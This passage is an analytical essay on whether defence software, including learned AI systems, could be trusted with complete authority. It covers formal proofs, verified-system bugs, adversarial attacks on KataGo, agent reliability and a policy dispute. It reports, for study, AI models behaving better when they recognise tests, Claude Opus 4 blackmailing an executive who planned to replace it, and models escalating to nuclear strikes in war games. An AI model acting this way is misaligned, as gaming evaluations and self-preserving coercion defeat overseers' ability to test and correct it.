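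The proof that the seL4 kernel is correct has 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of the kernel's C code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that it would fill about 3,500 sheets of A4. The proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line of C. Nine of those person-years went into general tools and methods, and Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only six.

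At that lower rate, ten million lines would need nearly 7,000 person-years, or 700 people working for ten years. A rich country could afford that, but the estimate is probably much too low, because work on a proof can grow faster than the program. One feature the team added changed less than 5 per cent of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort. Small local changes took little work. A defence program that had to keep up with new enemy weapons would probably need both kinds of change.

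The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler (the program that translates C into machine code), the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. It also covered only a single processor. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports later proofs about the machine code, security properties and system start-up. The group could therefore drop some assumptions, but it still has to assume that the hardware works.

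Military engineers have used seL4 as well. Between 2012 and 2017 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for work that put it into an unmanned Boeing helicopter and self-driving Army trucks. Professional hackers given control of one part of the helicopter's computer could not break out and interfere with its flight. This is good evidence that proofs can protect real military equipment, but the kernel's task there was to keep programs apart, which is much easier to define than winning a battle.

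### Who checks the proof?

Before Parnas, De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) had raised a similar worry about long proofs in a well-known paper. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result. They thought nobody would do that for the long, tedious proof of a program. They also predicted that a programmer who gave a real program to an automatic verifier would only ever get the answer "NOT VERIFIED".

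The seL4 result refutes that prediction, at least for programs of its size. The social argument is also much weaker now, because a computer can check every step of a proof that no human would want to read. Klein and colleagues' proof software can export its proofs for a small, separate program to check. People then need to trust only that small program and the definitions and assumptions the proof starts from.

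### Bugs around the proved parts

Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues had verified, along with other C compilers. They generated random programs and compared the results from each compiler. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) says that they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and that every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its unverified front end. After its developers fixed them, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more. Another problem came from CompCert's description of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of certain numbers.

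Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Such systems are closer to battle management than a kernel is, because many machines have to cooperate over an unreliable network. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
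|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

They had searched for more than eight months and had looked specifically for protocol bugs. Unverified systems of this kind often have such bugs, even after years of use, so finding none is impressive.

Most of the 16 bugs came from false assumptions. One system's designers assumed that the network would never lose or repeat a message, but chose a way of sending messages that allows both. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from some users. In another system, the server was written as if each request would arrive in one piece, and it crashed when one did not. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make the tools accept an incorrect program. One specification did not require the system to carry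 out each request exactly once, which would be a serious omission if the request were an order to fire.

Enemy action would probably break assumptions like these early in a war. But the bugs were concentrated in a small area, usually a few hundred lines of code, and Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for that area that detect 13 of the 16. A proof can therefore help even where it doesn't apply, by narrowing down where testers need to look.

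These systems also weaken Parnas's objection about concurrency. In 2016 researchers at Yale went further and verified CertiKOS, a kernel for several processors that share memory, the case Parnas considered especially difficult.

There has been less progress on hardware failure. In two of the three systems, the protocols let a group of five computers keep working after any two crash, and the proofs cover such crashes. But the proofs assume that a broken computer stops, so they do not cover the processors described earlier that keep running and give wrong answers. Nor do they cover an attack that destroys three of the five computers. Three of the bugs were in one system's unverified code for recovering from a crash. Engineers can now prove that software will survive the kinds of failure they specify, but an enemy may cause other kinds.

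### Proofs written by AI

Labour was the main cost of seL4's proof, and AI systems now do some of that work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave general-purpose language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program met it. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean (also popular with mathematicians). Most of the tasks were small, and newer models probably do better.

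In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger experiment in which an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. With little human help, the system proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan later ran automatic tests on the result. He found a memory bug in the software that runs Lean programs and another bug in an unverified part of the library, but no such bugs in the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues had found much the same pattern in systems verified by people.

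AI is better suited to proofs than to most programming, because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the model tries again, which mainly wastes computing time. Many of the AI-written bug fixes described earlier, by contrast, passed their tests and were still wrong. We can't tell from small programs how much work an AI-written proof of a large defence system would take, but effort is now a much weaker objection than it was in 1985 or even 2009. Companies have also begun to verify products they depend on. In December 2025 Amazon announced a verified component that keeps customers' programs apart on its newest servers.

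When proofs take little effort to produce, people still have to decide what to prove, and they may more easily miss a mistake in that decision if nobody has worked through the proof by hand.

### A proof is about a model

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) illustrates the difficulty with an imagined program that must split a number C into two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves it correct, enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which meet the specification. The programmer adds that neither number may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14.

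Smith therefore thought "correctness" was the wrong word. A proof establishes only that two descriptions, the specification and the program, are consistent with each other. Both rest on a model of the world that leaves most things out, and no mathematical theory can show whether the model has left out something that matters. The designers of the warning system at Thule had left out the moon, and Smith saw no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have led them to include it.

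The philosopher James Fetzer made the more sweeping claim in *Program Verification* (1988) that mathematicians can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about programs running on machines, which are physical. He called a reliable guarantee of a program's performance "not even a theoretical possibility". *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), an angry reply from ten researchers, called his target a "straw man" because people who verified programs had never promised certainty about hardware. Fetzer answered that proofs about physical systems are possible but never conclusive. The two sides were closer on that point than their tone suggests, and seL4's list of assumptions is consistent with both positions.

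Fetzer's argument does not settle the question. It applies equally to calculations about bridges, which people trust because engineers have good evidence that steel behaves as the equations predict. Nobody has comparable evidence that a defence system's model of the enemy is accurate.

Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a cynic might say a verified program has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They answered that seL4's specification is only a third as long as the C code and uses simpler ideas, so people can examine it more easily. That is a good answer for a kernel, whose designers decide what it should do. But even a one-line requirement can be unsafe, and the computing blogger egdaylight quotes Nancy Leveson's view that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

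### Trying to write a rule for an attack

The first tasks on Parnas's list for the SDI software were to warn of an attack and work out where it came from. Smith stated the basic requirement as "launch a missile only if the attack is real". A program cannot apply that rule directly because no sensor can measure whether an attack is real, so the designers must replace it with a rule about things that sensors can measure.

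Suppose S is the number of incoming missiles that satellites report and R is the number that radars report. A simple rule would be to declare an attack whenever S and R are both at least n. A programmer could write this in one line and prove it correct for every possible value of S, R and n. The proof would not help anyone choose n or decide whether such reports mean that a war has started.

Other simple rules have similar problems:

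| Declare an attack when... | What could trigger it falsely | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| the warning computer reports ten or more missiles | A training tape, as in 1979 | An attack with nine missiles |
| satellites and radars both report at least one missile | A research rocket | An attack that destroys the radars first |
| satellites report a missile, and radars either confirm it or have stopped working | Sunlight on clouds during a power cut at the radars | A nuclear bomb hidden in a ship |

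In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a research rocket rising off Norway and thought it might be an American missile fired from a submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but the message had not reached the radar crews. A designer could add an exception for rockets announced in advance, but the rule would then depend on every such message arriving. An enemy could also announce a research flight and launch a missile instead.

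More sensors would help with only some of these cases. If one officer launches a missile without orders, satellites and radars will detect it accurately, but the government under attack will still have to decide whether it is at war. It may not know which country's submarine fired the missile. Since complete authority covers every kind of force, the rule would also have to deal with an invasion, an attack on an ally, and a computer intrusion that shuts down the warning satellites. People with all the facts could still disagree about which of these justify war.

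The specification would also have to define the right response, including which targets to strike, with how many weapons, and when to stop. A government could declare a written policy to be the specification and order its engineers to prove that the program follows it. The program would then be correct by definition, but the policy might still be disastrous in a situation its writers had not imagined. Smith noted that societies do not expect soldiers to follow instructions blindly, and even punish them for obeying certain orders. They rely on the soldier's judgment where the instructions don't fit.

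Smith didn't think this automatically favoured people over machines. A person who has only a few seconds to decide also relies on a simplified model, and he thought both arrangements should make people uneasy. He suggested that treaties should aim to slow weapons down.

Proof could still make a defence system safer. Engineers could prove that the program never orders a launch in training mode, or on reports from only one kind of sensor. Rules like these are precise, and the record of seL4 suggests that a competent team could verify that the program follows them. They would prevent some false launches, provided the hardware worked and the operators had set the mode correctly. But even when the rules allowed a launch, a person or a program would still have to judge whether the country was under attack.

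## Systems that learn their behaviour from data

Nobody has written a reliable rule for recognising an attack, but computers can learn to recognise many things that nobody can define. Programmers never found good rules for telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and succeeded only when they let computers learn from many labelled examples. A government could try the same with warning data. It could also leave the judgment to a large language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text and can use facts that no warning program would include, such as a Soviet leader's visit to New York. Neither system would need a complete written rule, but engineers would find both harder to check than a program that follows one.

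### Parnas on artificial intelligence

In his essay on artificial intelligence, Parnas distinguished two meanings of the term. The first was any use of a computer on a problem that had previously needed human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but each program solved its own problem by ordinary engineering, and he found no general technique in it that SDI could use.

The second meaning was rule-based programming, in which programmers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and put them into a program. Parnas thought this was dangerous. The experts' rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers added another rule whenever they met a case the old ones did not handle. This usually produced a program whose behaviour was "poorly understood and hard to predict". He had read that even the field's standard success story, a program that configured VAX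 computers, had become a nightmare to maintain.

He also pointed out that SDI had no experts to copy. Rule-based programs imitated people who could already do the job, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys by watching them in ballistic flight.

Engineers now build most AI differently, so some of Parnas's criticisms no longer apply. He complained that the techniques did not generalise, but the same basic training method now works for speech, images, text and computer code. A system can also learn without experts. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which became the strongest Go program of its time by playing against itself, without studying any human games. But the program could use the rules of Go to determine whether it had won. SDI lacked experts, and a system trained to spot an enemy's decoys would lack data instead. It would need correctly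 labelled recordings of those decoys, which the enemy has every reason to keep secret.

Parnas's complaint about unpredictability applies even more strongly today. An engineer could at least read the rules in a rule-based program.

### Full coverage from a single question

Most learned systems are neural networks, in which the computer multiplies the input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats the process through many layers. During training, it compares its outputs with the desired ones and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A large language model has billions of weights, but the program that uses them can be short. In 2023 the programmer Andrej Karpathy published one of about 700 lines that could run a model with seven billion weights.

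Nearly all of the 700 lines of code run whatever the input is. A tester could therefore get close to 100 per cent statement coverage by asking the model one question, but would learn only how it answers that question. A proof that the code was correct would show that the computer multiplies and adds correctly, but not that the model gives good answers.

Researchers have looked for a better measure. The 2017 paper on the testing tool DeepXplore proposed neuron coverage, which counts how many of a network's artificial neurons a set of tests activates. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests with higher neuron coverage were not reliably better at exposing failures.

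A programmer can fix an ordinary bug by changing particular lines, but the usual way to correct a neural network is to train it further, which changes weights that also affect its other behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. This shows that training on a narrow task can change behaviour that testers might not think to recheck, although it doesn't show how often a well-meant correction would do so, because Betley and colleagues used bad examples on purpose.

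### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

For a learned system, the counterpart of an untested code path is an input unlike anything in its training data. KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, was vulnerable to such inputs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the second program.

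The opposing program won by drawing KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding it. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

KataGo had trained on millions of games against itself, in which such positions were unlikely to arise. Its developers later added some of these positions to its training. A 2024 follow-up study tested this defence and two others, and newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations of the same trick.

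The attackers could practise against KataGo as often as they liked. An enemy might not have such access to a defence system, so keeping the system secret would give it some protection. But the trick also worked to some extent against other Go programs that the attackers had not practised against, so an enemy could perhaps find weaknesses by studying a similar system of its own.

### Better at tasks, only slightly more reliable

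Developers usually report how many tasks a model completes, which does not show whether it would complete the same ones again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models worked as agents, meaning they could take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. Each attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults.

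One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. Two agents that both complete 90 per cent of tasks on average can have different average scores on this measure. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on every run of every task scores 0.64.

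Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, even though newer models completed many more tasks. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all in the research tasks. Most models coped well with technical faults, but many did worse when somebody merely reworded the instructions. Newer models were better at estimating their average chance of success but, on the research tasks, not noticeably better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong.

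The evidence covers only two sets of tasks, neither of them military, and one way of turning each model into an agent for each set. The overall score also depends on how the researchers combined their measures. Consistency alone is not enough for a defence system. A majority vote over several runs can reduce random errors, but it would not have corrected KataGo's blind spot, which was the same in every copy.

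METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. In late 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80 per cent chance only for tasks of up to 27 minutes. The slightly older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could handle much shorter tasks at 50 per cent (2 hours 42 minutes) but slightly longer ones at 80 per cent (32 minutes).

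METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as a power of the task's length. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 99 per cent chance of success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. This estimate is only a rough illustration because it goes far beyond the data. Later models can also do much longer tasks at both 50 and 80 per cent success. But even 99 per cent success would mean 1 error in 100, and a machine judging American false alarms would need to make no more than 1 in 10,000.

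### When a model recognises a test

Some language models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 samples into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the experiment, the model also had to state whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test, though something else about those runs could explain the difference.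 Later that year, Anthropic's researchers tested for a causal link in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. In some tests the model then behaved worse, which suggests that recognition had contributed to its better behaviour.

Testing supports weaker conclusions if a system can recognise simulations. Suppose a defence system passes 3,000 simulated attacks, but it recognises 99 per cent of them as simulations and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 tests are evidence of how it would behave in a real attack, so the owner can claim a failure rate below about 10 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. The owner also has no reliable way of knowing the 99 per cent figure.

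Ordinary software can behave differently under test as well. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected an official test, and an inspector with access to the code could have looked for those instructions. But a learned system can behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and researchers can only partly work out what its weights do.

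A system might also mistake a real attack for a test. Every attack in its training would have been a simulation, so the data would support classifying the first real one as another exercise. This would be a failure on demand, the opposite of the error in 1979, when NORAD's computers presented an exercise as a real attack.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models handle decisions about nuclear war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 invented situations to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 76 of them, the model had to advise a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. It could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times.

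All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

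Part of the inconsistency comes from the method. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes answers more random, which an owner could turn down. They also had no human answers for comparison, and generals might disagree just as much. The options did not include asking for more information, which officers did first in several real false alarms.

Details that should not matter can also change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) had nine models play a game over an imaginary resource, changing only the language of the instructions. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them won the game at once, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would launch in a real crisis. Several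 models also refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a war game may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour outside one.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer simulations in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the 21 games, though a signal could be as little as putting forces on alert. Claude escalated at least as far as tactical nuclear strikes in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents built into the game made its chosen attack or threat more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

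GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it lost to both rivals every time and reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in only about one game in six. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, but a real attack would come with a deadline. The number of games was small, and Payne acknowledged that the scenarios differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation.

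These were general-purpose models, and newer ones or models trained for military use might behave differently. An owner would have to test its own model and repeat the tests after each round of training.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to a count by Jensen and colleagues. Governments and AI companies agree less about other weapons. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons. A year later, Anthropic and the US defence department argued publicly over whether language models were reliable enough to choose targets.

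American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the dispute to autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

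Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help make the systems more reliable. He did not give the models' failure rate or say what rate would be low enough, so outsiders cannot check the claim against a number.

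The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. According to Fortune (2026), his under secretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S. military". President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government also raised reliability in court, arguing that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

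Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong target, while the government feared that it would refuse to act when needed, which is a failure on demand. Both fears are reasonable. Training a model to refuse less often would probably make it more likely to carry out an order it should have questioned, and any warning system has a similar trade-off.

The courts have so far disagreed. In August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. It also noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a similar order under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges considered it reasonable to worry that people could die if a model refused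 to cooperate during an operation. Their evidence included Claude's refusal of some researchers' requests at a government agency. According to the California ruling, this was a health agency using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said on 20 November that it probably would.

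The dispute was about permission for future uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model in autonomous weapons. Such weapons would have far less power than a system with complete authority, because people would still decide whether to go to war and where to send the weapons.

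### Could learned systems handle surprises better?

A written rule can give an absurd answer in a situation its author never considered, as the warning program did when the moon rose over Thule. A learned system may have been trained on a similar case. Language models have also been trained on text about moonrises, research rockets and Soviet politics, so they could in principle use the outside facts that helped officers recognise false alarms. Parnas had in mind programs that contained only what somebody had thought to put in them, and this reply to him is stronger now than it would have been in 1985.

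Driverless cars provide some support. Their software relies heavily on learning, and city streets regularly produce situations that nobody planned for. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The company has an interest in that result, but the result rests on extensive real driving. But Waymo could learn from each mistake, its cars can usually stop when they are unsure, and other drivers were not studying the cars to make them crash, as an enemy would.

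A direct comparison would be better evidence. Two teams could each build a warning system, one that follows written rules and one that learns from data, and then stop changing them. A third team would write new scenarios, including false alarms and real attacks, and some of its members could look for weaknesses in both systems. The team could not simply reuse the alarm that Petrov faced, because language models' training data includes accounts of it and how it ended. The judges would have to count false launches and missed attacks separately, since a system that never launched would have a perfect record on false alarms.

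Such a trial could give a clear result fairly quickly. If the written rules failed in 30 per cent of scenarios and the learned system in 10 per cent, 100 scenarios would probably be enough to show that the learned system was better. But its failure rate would still be a thousand times a target of 1 in 10,000. Showing that a system met that target would take a much longer trial, and the results would be valid only if the system did not recognise the trial as a test.

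## What designers and the public would need in order to trust the system

People can be wrong about whether a system deserves their trust. According to Premise 4, neither designers nor the public could have good grounds for confidence in a defence system, however confident they felt. But whether people actually trust the system matters too, because a government could hand complete authority to one that its advisers and voters wrongly trusted.

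### Seven sources of trust

In its 1988 report, the Office of Technology Assessment listed seven things that lead people to trust large software systems. It thought the telephone network had all seven. SDI lacked the first five, and nobody could judge the last two because SDI's software had no design yet. The last column of the table extends the comparison to a system with complete authority. "Missing in principle" marks anything that no amount of money or research could supply before the war the system is meant to fight.

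| Source of trust | Telephone network | System with complete authority |
|---|---|---|
| Long use | Customers use it constantly, and often misdial or overload it | Missing in principle for a major war |
| Predictable environment | Engineers can count calls, and they choose the signals | Missing in principle |
| Cheap failures | Callers redial, and engineers route calls around broken switches | Missing in principle |
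| Stable requirements | The company mostly decides what changes | Missing in principle where the enemy forces changes |
| Well-understood predecessors | About a century of them | Missing so far |
| Simple design | Yes | Missing so far |
| Disciplined development | Yes | Missing so far |

Long use is the most convincing evidence of reliability when it includes abuse. A car that starts on freezing mornings, for example, will probably start on a mild one. This reasoning would not work for a defence system, because nothing in peacetime is harsher than a nuclear war. The system would also face an enemy who wants it to break down, whereas people who cheat a telephone company want its network to keep working so that they can use it.

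Failures would be serious partly because the system would have complete authority. The Office pointed out that most computer systems in critical jobs, such as autopilots and the controls of nuclear power stations, have human operators, and that people ultimately trust the operator. A government could make failures less serious by giving someone a veto, but the system would then no longer have complete authority.

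Changing requirements can ruin software even when no enemy forces the changes. While programmers were writing the combat software for a new class of American destroyers, the Navy added active electronic warfare to the requirements, then removed it a year later. On the first ship's maiden voyage, its captain reported that software defects left the ship unable to do its job. The Office thought the changes were probably one of several causes. The Navy could have refused to make them, but the owner of a defence system cannot ignore an enemy's new missile. Treaties limiting new weapons might slow such changes.

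Earlier systems to build on are easier to supply. American missile defences descended from the gun directors of the Second World War, one of which eventually achieved a 90 per cent success rate against German flying bombs. Each later system usually changed only one or two components and part of the mission. Nobody has built a predecessor for a system with complete authority, but a government could run such a predecessor in an advisory role for decades and compare its assessments with human commanders' judgments. This would show how it handled false alarms, but not an attack.

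Simple design and disciplined development depend on the builders, and the SDI organisation's early spending was not encouraging. The Office calculated that about 28 per cent of the $276 million for battle management went to simulation, 2 per cent to proving software correct and 1 per cent to fault tolerance.

The list describes how people came to trust existing systems, but it does not rule out other grounds for trust. Engineers supported a failure rate for the Sizewell B reactor's protection system without waiting for real emergencies, because they could simulate realistic ones, even though a failure there would be serious. A predictable environment can therefore make up for a lack of long use. It is perhaps the most important item on the list, but also the one an enemy can most easily take away.

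### A "significant probability" of failure

The Office concluded that the shield had a "significant probability" of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as performing at 10 per cent or less of the expected level, so a shield designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The Office admitted that the 10 per cent figure was arbitrary. A shield that stopped 2,000 would not meet this definition, even though the other 8,000 would get through.

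The Office gave no number for the probability. It wrote that any estimate of the software's dependability would have to be subjective, because nobody would have data from battle. Its own warning was therefore as subjective as its opponents' optimism. The Office had stronger grounds for saying that no amount of peacetime testing could rule out a catastrophic failure. It also thought the software might never pass its peacetime tests, because fixing the problems found in one test could cause failures in the next.

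The press overstated the finding. The Los Angeles Times, for example, called such a failure likely. In May 1988 the directors of the Office and of the SDI organisation explained in a joint letter to the Washington Post that a significant probability was not the same as a likelihood.

The Heritage Foundation went further in *The Strategic Defense Initiative: Myth and Reality* (1988), claiming that the Office had meant only a theoretical possibility and that the chances of failure were "remote". Heritage was right about the newspapers but wrong about the report, which explained a significant probability as "one large enough to take seriously". A chance of 10 or 20 per cent would fit that description without being either likely or remote.

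Heritage also argued that the armed forces accept some risk of failure in every weapon, so it was unreasonable to hold a defensive one to a higher standard. But missiles usually fail one at a time, whereas a shared bug could disable a whole shield. If 10 per cent of missiles fail, the rest still work, but a shield with a 10 per cent chance of complete failure might leave the country with no defence. A government could therefore reasonably demand more evidence of reliability for a shield than for a missile.

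Heritage's better point was that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the first phase of SDI to stop at least 30 per cent of Soviet warheads, not all of them. That makes the software's task easier, but it does not show whether the software would meet that goal.

The SDI organisation replied that its software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. According to the Office, it added that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without testing either as a complete system. These examples show that governments do put such systems into service, but they are weaker evidence that SDI would deserve trust. The Air Force could test Minuteman missiles one at a time and learn a good deal about the rest. Aegis had been used only in simulations and tests when the Office was writing, so the Navy's trust in it had not yet been shown to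 be justified.

A government might also deploy the system without good reason to trust it. The Office accepted that politicians could decide to trust software that had passed every peacetime test, because its main purpose was deterrence. Bowyer reports that in 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld expected to deploy some missile defences before testing was complete, and argued that even one that did not work properly would make an adversary hesitate. As explained earlier, deterrence does not address the risk of a false launch.

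### Why experts with the same facts disagreed

Parnas and Seitz both sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's report, and Bowyer notes that each already knew the other's argument when they debated at MIT, so a lack of information does not explain the dispute.

One reason is that the experts had different goals in mind. In 1990 an Air Force captain, Adams, compared their opinions in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*. He reported that Parnas took Reagan's phrase "impotent and obsolete" to require the elimination of both countries' nuclear arsenals. Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport panel, thought that any progress towards a complete missile defence would be a major accomplishment. A shield that stopped half the warheads would therefore have been a great success by Cohen's standard but a failure by Parnas's.

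Parnas and the Office also disagreed about what counted as a catastrophic failure. Parnas told the Office that one would occur, even without a war, if the country relied on the system and somebody then discovered a major flaw that left the country defenceless. The Office considered only how many warheads the system stopped.

Frederick Brooks told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why engineers could not build the SDI software with existing methods. But he had also written that the first version of a large system is usually barely usable, and he advised developers to plan to throw it away. The two views are consistent if engineers have time to learn from the first version. With SDI, they might have discovered only during an attack that the first version was barely usable.

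Some experienced developers took a middle position. They told the Office that the software was worth trying to build in phases, with realistic tests at each stage, as long as the government was prepared to abandon it if nobody could show that it was trustworthy. Adams found that both sides agreed on some practical steps, such as settling the overall design before writing the software and setting up a national test centre.

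Much of the disagreement was about how much evidence would be enough. The two sides could have narrowed it by agreeing beforehand on a result that would change their minds, such as the software surviving a set number of simulated attacks designed by an independent team. Parnas would still have objected that the team might not anticipate what the Soviet Union would do.

### What people tell pollsters

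ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February survey of 1,976 American adults, conducted during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Of those surveyed, 79 per cent thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and three-quarters thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

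Public support for human control over lethal force depends on how the question is worded. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 2,200 adults in March whether decisions about lethal force in war "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI, and 75 per cent agreed. When asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to take a life without a human making the final decision, 57 per cent disagreed and 29 per cent agreed. Since 75 and 29 add up to 104, at least 4 per cent of the sample agreed with both statements. They may have wanted human judgment as a general rule with some exceptions, or they may not have given the questions much thought.

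Many people also object to a smaller military role for AI. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in which a slight majority opposed the military's use of AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it.

In a survey described in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 96 per cent of respondents who work in national security agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent agreed that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command and communication systems.

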